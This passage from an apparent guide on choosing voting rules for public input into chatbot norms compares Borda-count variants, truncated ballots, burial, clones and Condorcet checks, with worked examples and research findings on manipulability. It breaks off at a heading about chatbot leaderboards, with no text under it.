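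A Borda count gives those arbitrary places as much weight as the considered ones. Suppose 24 of V's 45 supporters are sure only that they want V, so they toss a coin to order B and R. About 12 of them will put B last, and V will probably win even though nobody meant to bury any option.

The obvious remedy is to accept truncated ballots, which rank only some of the options. But as Terzopoulou and Endriss point out in *The Borda Class*, a voter who leaves options unranked may be indifferent between them or may never have compared them. Either way, the count has to give those options some number of points, and that number can decide the winner.

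### Three ways to score a blank

Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three conventions. Suppose there are m options and a voter ranks k of them.

- **Zero scoring** gives the ranked options their usual m − 1, m − 2 and so on, and every unranked option nothing.
- **Shared points** gives the ranked options the same, and splits the points for the remaining places equally, so that each unranked option gets (m − k − 1)/2. The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed this version. It gives each option what a coin toss would give it on average.
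- **The modified Borda count** gives k points to the voter's first choice, k − 1 to the second and so on down to 1, and nothing to the rest. A voter who ranks one option therefore gives it a single point.

Some authors write the modified count in another form, which they call "optimistic". Ranked options keep their usual points, and every unranked option gets the points for the next place down. This raises every option's score on a ballot by the same amount, so the result doesn't change.

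The three conventions agree on complete ballots, but they differ sharply once V's supporters start to rank V and nothing else.

| Convention | Points from a ballot for V alone | Such ballots needed to elect V | Buriers needed to elect V | Totals if both large groups truncate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero scoring | V 2, B 0, R 0 | 11 | 11 | B 95, V 90, R 30 |
| Shared points | V 2, B ½, R ½ | 21 | 11 | B 117.5, V 110, R 72.5 |
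| Modified count | V 1, B 0, R 0 | No number is enough | 11 | B 70, V 60, R 45 |

Under zero scoring, each truncated ballot takes one point from B, as burial does, and sharing halves that loss. Under the modified count, a complete ballot from V's side gives V 3 points and B 2, while a ballot for V alone gives them 1 and 0. Either ballot puts V one point ahead of B, so B keeps its 10-point lead even if all 45 voters on V's side truncate.

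On longer ballots, truncation can work as well as burial. With the two filler options F1 and F2 on the ballot, four voters ranking only V would elect V if unranked options scored zero, the same number as with burial. It would take seven if unranked options shared the remaining points.

#### What last place is worth

Whether last place earns zero points or one matters only when some ballots are incomplete. Fox and Bruyns use a version of zero scoring in which last place earns one point and an unranked option earns none. Under this rule, a ballot for V alone in the example would lower B's score by two points instead of one. Six such ballots would elect V, making truncation nearly twice as effective as burial.

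This detail would have reversed the result of a real contest in their data, a two-candidate race in San Leandro, California, in 2018. In that race, 11,902 voters preferred Aguilar and 11,358 preferred Thomas. But more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other candidate blank, so Thomas would have won the Borda count by 30,286 points to 30,226. If last place had earned nothing, like a blank, Aguilar would have won.

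### When both sides truncate

The one real advantage of zero scoring is that V's supporters can withhold points from B without giving them to R. If both large groups rank only their favourite, B, the sincere winner, still wins with 95 points to V's 90 and R's 30. If both groups bury instead, R wins with 115. R stays at 30 however many people in the two groups truncate, so the worst truncation can do is make V win instead of B.

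B still wins only because R's 15 supporters continue to rank it second. If six of them also stopped after their first choice, V would win by 90 to 89. If all 100 people each ranked only one option, the count would become a plurality vote, and V would win, as it did when people named only their favourite. This would happen under all three conventions, because a ballot that ranks one option can only favour that option over the others.

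Voters who stop early because they are tired can do the same damage. Suppose the 85 supporters of V and B submit complete ballots, but 11 of R's 15 supporters stop after writing R. Under every convention, each of those 11 ballots cuts B's lead over V by one point, so V, the option those voters like least, wins by a point. The modified count removes the reward for truncating on purpose, but it can't recover preferences that tired voters never wrote down.

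None of the three conventions prevents burial either. Voters who are allowed to truncate can still submit a full insincere ranking, and all three conventions score full ballots exactly as the ordinary Borda count does. V's side therefore still needs only 11 people to write V, R, B. Only removing the lower ranks would prevent burial completely, and that would turn the count into a plurality vote.

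### How often truncation pays

*To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect...* (Kamwa, 2021) calculates how often a group of voters could get its favourite elected by leaving out its lower preferences. The calculation covers three options and a very large electorate, and treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely. Under the Borda count, a group could do this in 37.1% of cases with zero scoring, in 17.8% with shared points, and in none under the optimistic convention.

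Real ballots show a similar pattern. Fox and Bruyns recounted the ballots from 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023, from school boards to presidential primaries, in which voters had ranked the candidates for an instant runoff. They used five versions of the Borda count, the three above and two that share points among unranked candidates but widen the gaps near the top of the ballot. With six candidates, the "quadratic" version gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the "exponential" version gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

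To look for truncation failures, they took each losing candidate and cut off every ballot that ranked this candidate above the winner, ending it just before the winner's name. If that didn't reveal a failure, they tried smaller groups of ballots and other cuts. The table also shows how often compromising could have elected a losing candidate, how often removing losing candidates would have changed the winner (spoilers), and how often a Condorcet winner or a candidate with a majority of first places lost.

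| Failure | Zero scoring | Shared points | Modified count | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 46.6% | 22.3% | Impossible | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Compromise | 10.0% | 13.8% | 20.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Spoilers | 3.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Majority favourite loses | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The spoiler rates cover only the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates, and the last row covers only the 228 in which someone had a majority of first places. All five versions chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections, so how blanks are scored usually doesn't change who wins.

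The truncation rates measure how often voters could gain by truncating, since they assume that everyone who could help does so. The 46.6% for zero scoring is also partly due to last place earning a point, because a rival left blank loses that point too. Most importantly for a developer, the study didn't test burial. The zero for the modified count means that voters can't gain by leaving options unranked, but it doesn't show whether or how much they could gain by ranking options dishonestly.

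### The case for the modified count

Peter Emerson and other campaigners began promoting the modified count in 1986 and set up the de Borda Institute in 1997. Emerson (2012), in *The de Borda Institute*, an entry on a website about public participation, calls the method "a most accurate measure of collective opinion". According to Fox and Bruyns, his main argument is that zero scoring encourages people to rank only their favourite. If enough of them do, the count becomes plurality voting, which Borda designed his method to replace. The modified count gives voters a reason to rank more options, because each further option they rank raises the scores of those above it.

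Kamwa's *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* (2022) confirms the argument about incentives: under the modified count, nobody can gain by ranking only some of the options. Emerson suggests that Borda, who gave one point to the last preference, may have had this method in mind, but Fox and Bruyns think Borda assumed that every voter would rank every option.

Their own objection is that the modified count treats voters unequally. With five candidates, a complete ballot gives out 15 points and a ballot with three names only 6. These totals alone are weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the optimistic way of writing the same rule gives short ballots more points than full ones. The gaps between options are a better measure, and they do shrink on short ballots. A complete ballot from one of V's supporters puts V one point ahead of B and two ahead of R, while a ballot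 for V alone puts it one point ahead of each.

A popular option can lose when many of its supporters rank nothing else. In a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance got 52% of the first-place votes, and 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else, compared with 1,708 of the 4,208 people who put Louis Flora first. Vance won the actual election, an instant runoff, and would have won under zero scoring. Flora would have won by 1,192 points under the modified count and by 92.5 with shared points. Some of Vance's supporters may have had no view about the other two candidates, yet the modified count would have treated their ballots as showing a weaker preference for Vance.

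The modified count can also elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest, which the Borda count can't do on complete ballots. Fox and Bruyns give an example with 14 voters. Two rank A, B, C, two rank A, C, B, five rank only B and five rank only C. A loses to both B and C by five votes to four, but wins with 12 points to their 11 each. Zero scoring can also elect such an option. Fox and Bruyns prove that sharing the points prevents this.

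This is because sharing keeps the link between Borda points and head-to-head contests. Under zero scoring, an option's points depend only on how many others the voter ranked below it, and under the modified count only on how many the voter ranked above it. Sharing uses both numbers and treats two options the voter left unranked as tied. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that, of the three methods, only sharing always declares a complete tie when every head-to-head contest is tied.

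### Approval voting, a ballot with no order

A more drastic way to shorten the task is to drop the ranking. In approval voting, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The ballot resembles the agree-or-disagree votes on Polis, though the count is simpler.

If everyone in the example approves of their first two choices, B wins with 100 approvals to V's 85 and R's 15. V's supporters can make V win if 16 of them don't approve B, compared with 11 buriers under the Borda count, and they don't have to support R. If both large groups approve only their favourite, B wins with 55 to V's 45 and R's 15.

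That protection disappears if voters must approve a fixed number of options. Suppose everyone has to approve exactly two, and each large group wants to hurt the other's favourite. All 85 people in those groups would have to approve R, which would win with 100 approvals. A required approval has the same effect as a required rank, because people who want to withhold support from a rival have to give it to another option.

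Approval voting isn't clearly safer overall. In Green-Armytage's simulations, it was about as open to insincere voting as the Borda count, and more open to burying on its own. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski looked for sets of voters' rankings that would let a single voter gain by lying. They counted one rule as safer than another only if it was safe in every case where the other was. By that test, no fixed number of approvals is safer than any other.

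Approval voting also discards information that a developer may need. A mark for B doesn't show whether the person is one of the 40 who like it best or the 60 who merely accept it. The result also depends on how strict people are, and V would win if everyone approved only of their first choice.

### Asking everyone for the same number of ranks

Organisers can also fix how many options each voter ranks. In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) study a design in which every voter ranks their top k options and the count leaves out the rest.

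This limits how many points a burier can take from an option. On the five-option slate with F1 and F2, a burier with a complete ballot can take three points from B. If everyone ranks only two options, worth 2 points and 1 point, B still leads V by 140 to 130, but a burier can take only one point from B. V's side again needs 11 buriers to put V ahead, instead of 4.

The cap doesn't help against clones. If V2, a clone of V, is added to B, V and R and everyone ranks only their top two, V's supporters rank V and V2, which leaves no room for B. V wins by 35 points, the same margin as with complete ballots.

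A shorter ballot isn't always safer against a single insincere voter either. Teplova and Ianovski applied their test to Borda counts of different lengths and found that, with more than two voters, each length can be manipulated in some cases where another can't.

Short top lists can also miss broadly acceptable options, and finding those is the main reason to use the Borda count. If a slate has 50 options and a moderate one is everyone's tenth choice, it will appear on nobody's list of five. Bentert and Skowron prove that no method using only such lists can guarantee a winner with much more than a tenth of the points that the true Borda winner would get from full rankings.

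### Subsets that the organiser assigns

When voters choose which options to leave out, the gaps depend on their preferences, and V's supporters are the most likely to omit B. The organiser can instead choose at random which options each person sees. The gaps are then unrelated to voters' preferences, so the organiser can correct for them by dividing each option's points by the number of people who ranked it.

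In principle, each person needs to rank only two options, provided the pairs are chosen at random. An option's Borda score is the number of votes it wins in two-way contests against the other options, and random pairs sample those contests evenly. Bentert and Skowron prove that the expected scores put the options in the same order as the full Borda count.

#### What this does to burial

Burial therefore has proportionally the same effect when people rank only some of the options. Suppose 11 of V's supporters are willing to bury B. Only about a third of them will see B beside R and be able to do it, but only a third of all participants judge that pair, so each false answer counts for more. On average, V still edges ahead of B, as it does with complete rankings. A campaign can also still give its supporters one instruction that fits every subset: put B last unless the only alternative is worse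 for V.

Random subsets limit who can bury an option. V's supporters who see only B and V have no third option to rank above B, so they can do no better than choose V honestly. But those who see B and R can bury B by choosing R, without knowing anything about the rest of the ballot. Clones also still help V, since it gains a win from everyone who sees it beside V2.

#### How many people it takes

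Letting people rank only some of the options makes the result noisier. If a developer drew 1,000 people at random from a large population divided like the 100 voters, and each ranked every option, V would come out ahead of B less than 0.1% of the time. If each person instead ranked one random pair of options, V would come out ahead about 5% of the time with 1,000 people and about 30% with 100. Matching the accuracy of complete rankings would take nearly four times as many people.

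Bentert and Skowron sound more optimistic. They simulated elections with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, and found that a couple of hundred voters were usually enough for a good approximation. But they measured accuracy as the chosen candidate's true Borda score divided by the winner's, so electing V instead of B would count as 93% accurate. This is reassuring when a near-winner is good enough, but less so when a company is deciding whether its chatbot should give its political opinions.

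Random subsets did much better than top lists when voters' preferences had a clear structure, such as favouring the nearest candidate on a line, but worse when preferences had little structure. Opinions about how a chatbot should treat politics are probably quite structured, so random subsets are likely to work better for them.

Organisers who also want to know the head-to-head majorities need more data. For minimax, which depends on each option's worst head-to-head result, Bentert and Skowron got good results with 50 candidates only when about 1,000 voters each ranked eight. The task is easier with fewer options. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen tested random pairs on seven-candidate elections built from Yahoo! users' ratings of musical artists, and reports that the method usually found the Condorcet winner.

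### Which ballot to use

For a slate of up to about five options, a developer should ask for a complete ranking but let people leave the lowest places blank. Unranked options should share the remaining points equally, with last place worth zero. Sharing accommodates people who have no further opinion and makes strategic truncation only half as effective as burial. Giving unranked options zero is better if the developer expects heavy strategic voting from both sides, because each side can then lower the score of the other's option without electing R. The modified count is better suited to groups whose members can all be expected to rank everything, such as committees, than to public surveys, where one side may have less patience than the other.

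For a longer slate, the developer should give each person a random subset of three to five options, chosen so that every pair appears together equally often, and ask them to rank all of those. A few hundred participants can show which options are clearly unpopular. If the leaders are as close as B and V, the developer should ask a new sample to rank all the leading options.

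## Adding pairwise checks to the count

V's supporters can take points away from B, but they can't change the head-to-head result between B and V. All 45 of them already rank V above B, and the other 55 rank B above V whatever V's supporters do. A pairwise check means looking at these majorities before accepting a Borda result. It needs no extra questions if people submit complete rankings, because each ranking contains a vote in every two-way contest.

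Once a developer adds such a check, V's supporters have to weaken B indirectly, by ranking R above B to shrink or eliminate B's majority over R. That takes far more people than overturning a 10-point lead.

### Five procedures on the same ballots

Black's rule, named after the economist Duncan Black, is the simplest way to add pairwise checks. The organiser compares every pair of options. If one option beats all the others, it wins; otherwise, the Borda winner wins.

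Suppose k of V's supporters submit the ranking V, R, B. B then gets 85 − k votes against R. With 34 buriers, B still beats R by 51 to 49 and remains the Condorcet winner. With 35, B and R tie 50–50, so neither beats every rival, and V still loses to B by 55 to 45. The rule therefore falls back on the Borda totals, which are now 130 for V, 105 for B and 65 for R, and V wins.

Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule run the Borda count several times. Nanson's rule eliminates every option whose score is at or below the average, recounts the ballots with the remaining options, and repeats until one is left. Baldwin's rule eliminates only the lowest scorer in each round. Both always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that option gets more than half of the votes in each of its pairwise contests, so its score is above the average in every round and it is never eliminated.

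With three options and 100 voters, the average Borda score is 100. On the sincere ballots, both rules eliminate R first, and B then beats V by 55 to 45. To prevent this under Nanson's rule, 40 of V's supporters have to bury B, which lowers B's score from 140 to 100 and eliminates it together with R. Some versions eliminate only options that score strictly below the average, so they require 41 buriers.

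Under Baldwin's rule, burial alone never works. Even if all 45 of V's supporters bury B, B has 95 points and R has only 75, so R goes out first and B beats V. V's supporters could still win with a more complicated plan, in which 12 of them vote V, R, B and 29 vote R, V, B. The scores would be 101 for V, 100 for R and 99 for B, so B would go out and V would beat R by 56 to 44. But exactly 29 or 30 of the 41 have to put R first. If 32 did so, V would go out first and R would win.

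Minimax elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. V's worst result is 45 votes, against B. On the sincere ballots, B's worst is 55 votes, against V, so B wins. If 41 voters bury B, it gets only 44 votes against R, and V wins.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, has the same threshold for a different reason. With 41 buriers, the majorities form a cycle: B beats V with 55 votes, V beats R with 85, and R beats B with 56. Schulze also counts V's indirect win over B through R, and gives it the strength of the weaker of its two steps, which is 56. B's direct win over V has only 55, so V wins.

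| Rule | Buriers needed to elect V | Share of V's 45 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 11 | 24% |
| Black | 35 | 78% |
| Nanson | 40 | 89% |
| Minimax | 41 | 91% |
| Schulze | 41 | 91% |
| Baldwin | Impossible by burial alone | – |

At the rates Forsythe and colleagues found in the laboratory, there would be six to nine buriers, which is worryingly close to the Borda threshold but far from the others.

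### Clones, filler and fake ballots

Under Black's rule, adding the clone V2 doesn't change the winner on sincere ballots. B beats both V and V2 by 55 to 45 and R by 85 to 15. B is the Condorcet winner, so the rule elects it without using the Borda count, where V2 gives V a 35-point lead. V's side still needs 35 buriers.

Filler doesn't help V's supporters either. With F1 and F2 on the ballot, they still need 35 buriers under Black's rule, compared with four under the Borda count, because the extra places reduce B's points but don't lose it any more votes against R. The fallback applies only when there are 35 buriers, and V then wins with 330 points to R's 265 and B's 235.

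A clone could still decide the result if there were no Condorcet winner, since Black's rule would then use the ordinary Borda count. The Schulze method and ranked pairs avoid this because they are independent of clones even when majority preferences form a cycle.

The checks protect much less against fake respondents. Black's rule raises the number of fake V, R, B ballots needed to elect V from six to ten. Ten bring V level with B at 55 votes each, so the rule falls back on the Borda count, which V wins. Each fake ballot adds a vote for V over B that no counting method can distinguish from a real one.

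Pairwise checks also do little against mutual burial. If all 45 of V's supporters and all 40 of B's supporters bury each other's favourite, R beats B by 60 to 40 and V by 55 to 45. R is then the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots, so every rule in the table must elect it. Under Black's rule and minimax, as under the Borda count, R can win once 71 of these 85 supporters bury. The table therefore shows only how well the rules protect against burial by one organised side.

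### Whether a check can make things worse

*Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2016) studies coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters change their ballots together and get a result that all of them prefer. It proves that, for most common voting rules, if no group can do this under the original rule, then no group can do it after the organiser adds a step that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

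The theorem requires that, under the original rule, any majority that knows the other ballots can elect whichever option it likes. Durand and colleagues list the Borda count, plurality and instant-runoff voting among the rules that allow this. A rule that counts only last places doesn't meet this condition.

Suppose the original rule elects A on the sincere ballots and no group can change the result to its advantage.

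1. No majority prefers another option to A. If one did, it could elect that option, by the condition.
2. So no other option is the Condorcet winner, and the rule with the check also elects A.
3. Suppose a group now changes its ballots and gets C elected under the rule with the check. Everyone in the group prefers C to A, so by step 1 the group is not a majority, and nobody else has moved C above A.
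4. C therefore has no majority over A on the new ballots either, and can't have won as the Condorcet winner. It must have won through the fallback, which is the original rule.
5. The group could then have elected C under the original rule too, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The improvement is strict for the Borda count, meaning that the check protects some sets of preferences that would otherwise be open to manipulation. Suppose all 15 of R's supporters switched to ranking the options B, R, V. B would then have 55 of the 100 first places, a majority, but under the Borda count 26 of V's 45 supporters could still defeat it by burial. Under Black's rule they could not defeat B however they voted, because B would keep at least 55 votes against each rival.

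Letting people leave options unranked allows ties in their preferences, and Durand and colleagues show that the theorem then holds only if a pairwise win requires more than half of all voters. If 45% prefer one option, 40% prefer the other and the rest are indifferent, the first must not count as beating the second. They construct an instant-runoff election with 100 voters that nobody can manipulate until the organiser adds a looser check, under which an option wins if more voters prefer it than prefer its rival.

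Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, independently proved the main result for strict rankings. They also simulated three-candidate elections under 54 rules, drawing voters' preferences from two surveys and four mathematical models. Among the rules that don't let one voter decide the outcome, instant-runoff voting, with or without a Condorcet check first, resisted strategic voting best.

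This suggests replacing the Borda fallback in Black's rule with an instant runoff. In the example, 35 buriers stop B from being the Condorcet winner, but an instant runoff would then eliminate R, which has the fewest first places, and B would beat V by 55 to 45. To get B eliminated first, V's supporters would have to lift both V and R above B's 40 first places, but V and R have only 60 between them, so no set of ballots from V's side can elect V. An instant runoff used alone can eliminate a good compromise because few people rank it first. Checking for a Condorcet winner first limits this to cases where the compromise loses to or ties with at least one other option.

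### How the rules compare as options are added

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extended the comparison to all the standard rules that use rankings. The study starts from a deliberately simple model called the perturbed culture. Each voter has one fixed ranking, the same for all voters, with probability θ (the concentration), and otherwise has a ranking drawn completely at random.

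Durand proved that each rule has a critical value of the concentration θ. In a large electorate, some group can almost always change the result to its advantage if θ is below that value, and almost never if θ is above it. A rule with a lower critical value is therefore safer. The table gives the formula for m options and the critical values for three, five and ten options.

| Rules | Critical concentration | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
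|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Two-round runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black; Slater from m = 4; Copeland from m = 5 | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 25% | 29% | 31% |
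| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| **Borda count** | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Veto | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Young's rule elects the option that needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Slater's rule selects the order that contradicts the fewest majorities. Bucklin's rule elects the option with the best median rank. Veto elects the option with the fewest last places, and Kim–Roush repeatedly drops the options with more last places than average. Reward-model developers apply the Copeland rule, often unknowingly, when they keep only majority labels.

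#### Where the numbers come from

Let A be the option at the top of the special ranking and C its main challenger. A share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer C to A, and they all put C first and A last. A's remaining support against a third option D comes from the voters with the special ranking and the one-third of random voters who place A above both C and D, for a total share of θ + (1 − θ)/3.

Under Black's rule, A is safe if a majority still ranks it above D. This requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4. Adding more options doesn't change the calculation. Under minimax, A's share against D only has to exceed C's share against A, which requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2, or θ > 1/7.

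Under the Borda count, A leads by θ in its contest with C, but C gains (1 − θ)/3 on A against each of the other m − 2 options. A is safe only if θ > (m − 2)(1 − θ)/3, which gives the formula in the table. Each added option helps the challenger, as filler does in the example.

#### Films and elections

To test the model, Durand used 2,243 sets of rankings built from Netflix users' film ratings and 162 American elections collected by the organisation FairVote. Each set or election had between 3 and 11 options. Durand made several copies of each set, broke ties and filled in incomplete ballots at random, then had software search for a successful manipulation.

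With three options, the Borda count and Black's rule were manipulable about equally often in the Netflix data, as the model predicts. As the number of options grew, the Borda count became steadily more manipulable than Black's rule. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules were manipulable less often than Black's throughout. They matched minimax and Schulze on the shortest ballots but were manipulable more often than those rules on longer ones. The rate for instant-runoff voting stayed below 12% at every length. Rules that share a critical value also had similar rates. Among ballots with at least five options, rates within the minimax group differed by less than half a percentage point in both datasets, as did rates within the Baldwin group, apart from some Dodgson cases the software couldn't settle.

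The model predicted the order of the rules well for a formula that uses only the number of options. It was less accurate for Bucklin and for rules based on last places, and Coombs was consistently more vulnerable than expected. All the rules were safer in the political elections than in the film ratings, but their order was much the same in both.

Pairwise checks make a Borda count safer, but voters can still manipulate it. An option is a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals, more than half of the voters prefer it to both. No group of voters can overturn such an option under any rule that elects Condorcet winners. Only about 7% of the Netflix sets and 41% of the FairVote elections have one, and Durand found that Black's rule is manipulable in nearly all the rest.

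Like Green-Armytage's rates, these show only whether everyone who would gain could change the result by acting together. The example with 100 voters therefore counts as manipulable under every rule in the earlier table, including Baldwin's, because all 45 of V's supporters may take part. The test gives the same result whether manipulation takes 11 buriers or 35. With three options, Black's rule only slightly reduces how often manipulation is possible, but greatly increases the number of people it takes.

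B has 40 first places. If it gained six more from R's supporters, for a total of 46, V's supporters could not make it lose under minimax, Schulze, Nanson or Baldwin. Under Black's rule, B would need 51 to be safe.

### How hard it is to work out the ballots

A campaign also has to know what to tell its supporters. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s Voting Rules* that finding a successful set of false ballots is NP-hard under the Borda count when two voters coordinate, and under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules even for a single voter. Computer scientists know no method that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

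Such proofs concern the worst case on long ballots and offer little protection in practice. Davies and colleagues tested simple search methods that found the best possible manipulation of the Borda count in 99% of cases. The same kind of method was significantly less successful against Nanson's and Baldwin's rules. If ballots carry different weights, as they do when a survey company adjusts a sample to match the population, manipulation by a coalition is NP-hard with as few as three options under Baldwin's rule and four under Nanson's.

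With three to five options, a computer can solve any of these problems, so the more serious obstacle is getting people to vote as the solution requires. Under the Borda count, one instruction for all supporters is enough, but under Baldwin's rule the organiser of the 41-person plan has to give 12 supporters one instruction and the other 29 a different one. If a few of them don't follow their instructions, B or R wins.

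Both elimination rules have been used in real elections. The University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide and the state of Michigan have all used one or the other. Their main drawback for a public exercise is that they aren't monotonic, so an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher. A developer would find that hard to explain to those voters.

### What one false ballot is worth

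In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) make the best recent argument for the plain Borda count. They ask how many extra copies of an honest ballot a voter would need to do as well as with the best dishonest one. A rule's manipulation leverage is the largest number needed in any situation.

The Borda count has a leverage of m − 2, however many people vote. Black's rule has a leverage of n − 1, where n is the number of voters, and minimax has about (m − 2)n/(m − 1). Any rule that always elects an option with more than half of the first places has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a leverage below m − 2 at every size of electorate if it treats all voters equally and lets every option win on some set of ballots, so by this measure the Borda count is the best possible rule of this kind.

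In the example, each burier gives V one more point over B under the Borda count, and so does each extra honest ballot of V, B, R. One lie is therefore worth m − 2 honest votes, which is one vote with three options. Under Black's rule, if 34 people are already burying B, a 35th makes V win. To get the same result honestly, that person would need ten extra ballots, enough to bring V level with B at 55 each.

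Starting from the sincere ballots, 11 honest recruits would elect V under either rule. Electing V by burial would take 11 buriers under the Borda count and 35 under Black's rule. A campaign facing Black's rule would therefore do better to look for people who agree with it than to rely on burial.

The two measures therefore apply to different risks. Leverage matters most when a single well-informed voter might find the result close enough to change alone, which could happen on a panel of 17 people. In a large survey where nobody sees the other ballots, voters would have to form a group to change the result, so the size of the group they would need is the better guide.

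### The burial that remains

No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can prevent burial altogether. Durand and colleagues give an example with three voters, whose real rankings are A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. C beats each rival by two to one. If the first voter writes A, B, C instead, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule's fallback decides. If the fallback elects A, the burial has worked. If it elects B or C, burial works in a matching example with the letters exchanged.

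A pairwise check can guarantee that an option wins if it beats every other option head to head. Peters, in *Condorcet’s Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox*, proved that with four or more options, every rule with this guarantee sometimes gives a voter a better result for reversing their whole ranking. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) cites a related theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin, that under the same conditions every such rule sometimes gives a voter a better result for not voting. The article's own result is about manipulations that a group could easily spot, and it applies to any rule under which a majority can elect an option by ranking it first.

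If preferences are single-peaked, as in the example, and the number of voters is odd, no group can manipulate a Condorcet rule. Durand and colleagues stress that this holds only if the organiser also rejects ballots that are not single-peaked. The burier's ballot, V, R, B, is not. A developer could reject such ballots as implausible, but that would exclude anyone who sincerely wants either the chatbot's opinion or nothing.

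### When the majorities run in a circle

Real preferences rarely produce cycles. More than 99% of both the film and the election datasets have a Condorcet winner, so on most questions the choice of fallback matters only if somebody creates a cycle on purpose.

One way to deal with a cycle is to use a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities are chosen so that no other set of probabilities would be preferred to them on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%. Otherwise the lottery divides the probability among options in the cycle.

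Suppose all 45 of V's supporters bury B. B beats V by 10 votes, V beats R by 70 and R beats B by 20. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 70%, V 20% and R 10%. With these probabilities, the lottery's expected margin against each option is zero. Against V, for instance, a 70% chance of drawing B, which wins by 10 votes, offsets a 10% chance of drawing R, which loses by 70. V's supporters have turned a certain win for B into a 20% chance for V, but they have also accepted a 10% chance of R, the refusal they like least. An exact clone can't alter the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can.

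Randomness is better suited to training a chatbot than to writing its rules. A language model already samples its responses at random. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards the same kind of balance without first scoring each response.

A published norm has to tell people what to expect. If the developer chose the norm by a single random draw, it might have to announce that its chatbot will refuse to discuss politics because that option had a 10% chance and won, even though 85 of the 100 people prefer both alternatives to it. If the chatbot made a new draw for each conversation, two users with the same question could get different treatment, and neither could tell whether the chatbot had followed the rule. When there is a genuine cycle, it is more sensible to publish the three majorities and leave the decision to a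 named body, or to vote again on a better set of options.

### A narrow majority or a broad compromise

The most serious objection to a pairwise check is that it can replace an option nearly everyone accepts with one that a bare majority prefers. Suppose that 51 people rank the options V, B, R and 49 rank them B, R, V. The Borda count elects B with 149 points, against 102 for V and 49 for R. Black's rule elects V, which 49 people rank last.

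The case for B is strong here because everybody ranks it first or second. With benefits of 1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and last choices, B's total is 74.5 and V's is 51. V would have the higher total only if its supporters valued B at less than 0.04. A company has good reason to care more about the 49 who would object than about the two votes that separate the sides. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics usually object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

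The 49 people's ballots would look the same whether or not their objection to V was sincere. If they all sincerely ranked V second and R last, V would win the Borda count by 151 points to 149, but three of them could reverse that result by burying V. The case for B depends entirely on where its supporters placed R, and without R on the slate, V would have won by 51 to 49. The Borda count is a reliable measure of broad acceptability only when the people ranking have little reason to bury and nobody has chosen the options to favour one side.

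Even without a pairwise check, the majority can get V elected by burying B. If 48 of the 51 did so, V would win with 102 points to B's 101. The check therefore gives an organised majority nothing that it couldn't get by lying, and it prevents an honest majority from losing because of its honesty. In the original example, by contrast, the check protects the compromise, B, because the majority also prefers it and the threat comes from a minority of 45.

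Fox and Bruyns's recounts of American elections showed that the two approaches seldom conflict. In simulations by Green-Armytage and colleagues, when voters were sincere, most rules were about equally likely to elect the option with the highest total benefit. Adding a check therefore does little harm in ordinary cases.

When a vote binds the developer and campaigns can take part, a Condorcet check with an instant-runoff fallback is the better choice, or Black's rule if ease of explanation matters more. With a closed panel whose members have little at stake, a developer who wants a compromise can reasonably keep the Borda winner even when a narrow majority prefers another option. The developer has to announce that choice before the vote, because afterwards everyone will know which side it helps.

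## Testing a result before it becomes a rule

After people have voted, a developer can still check how easily the result could have been different. Most of the evidence so far comes from theory, simulations, laboratory elections and political ballots. The closest large test on AI data comes from leaderboards, which are websites that rank chatbots by popular vote using almost the same arithmetic as a Borda count.

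### Manipulating a chatbot leaderboard

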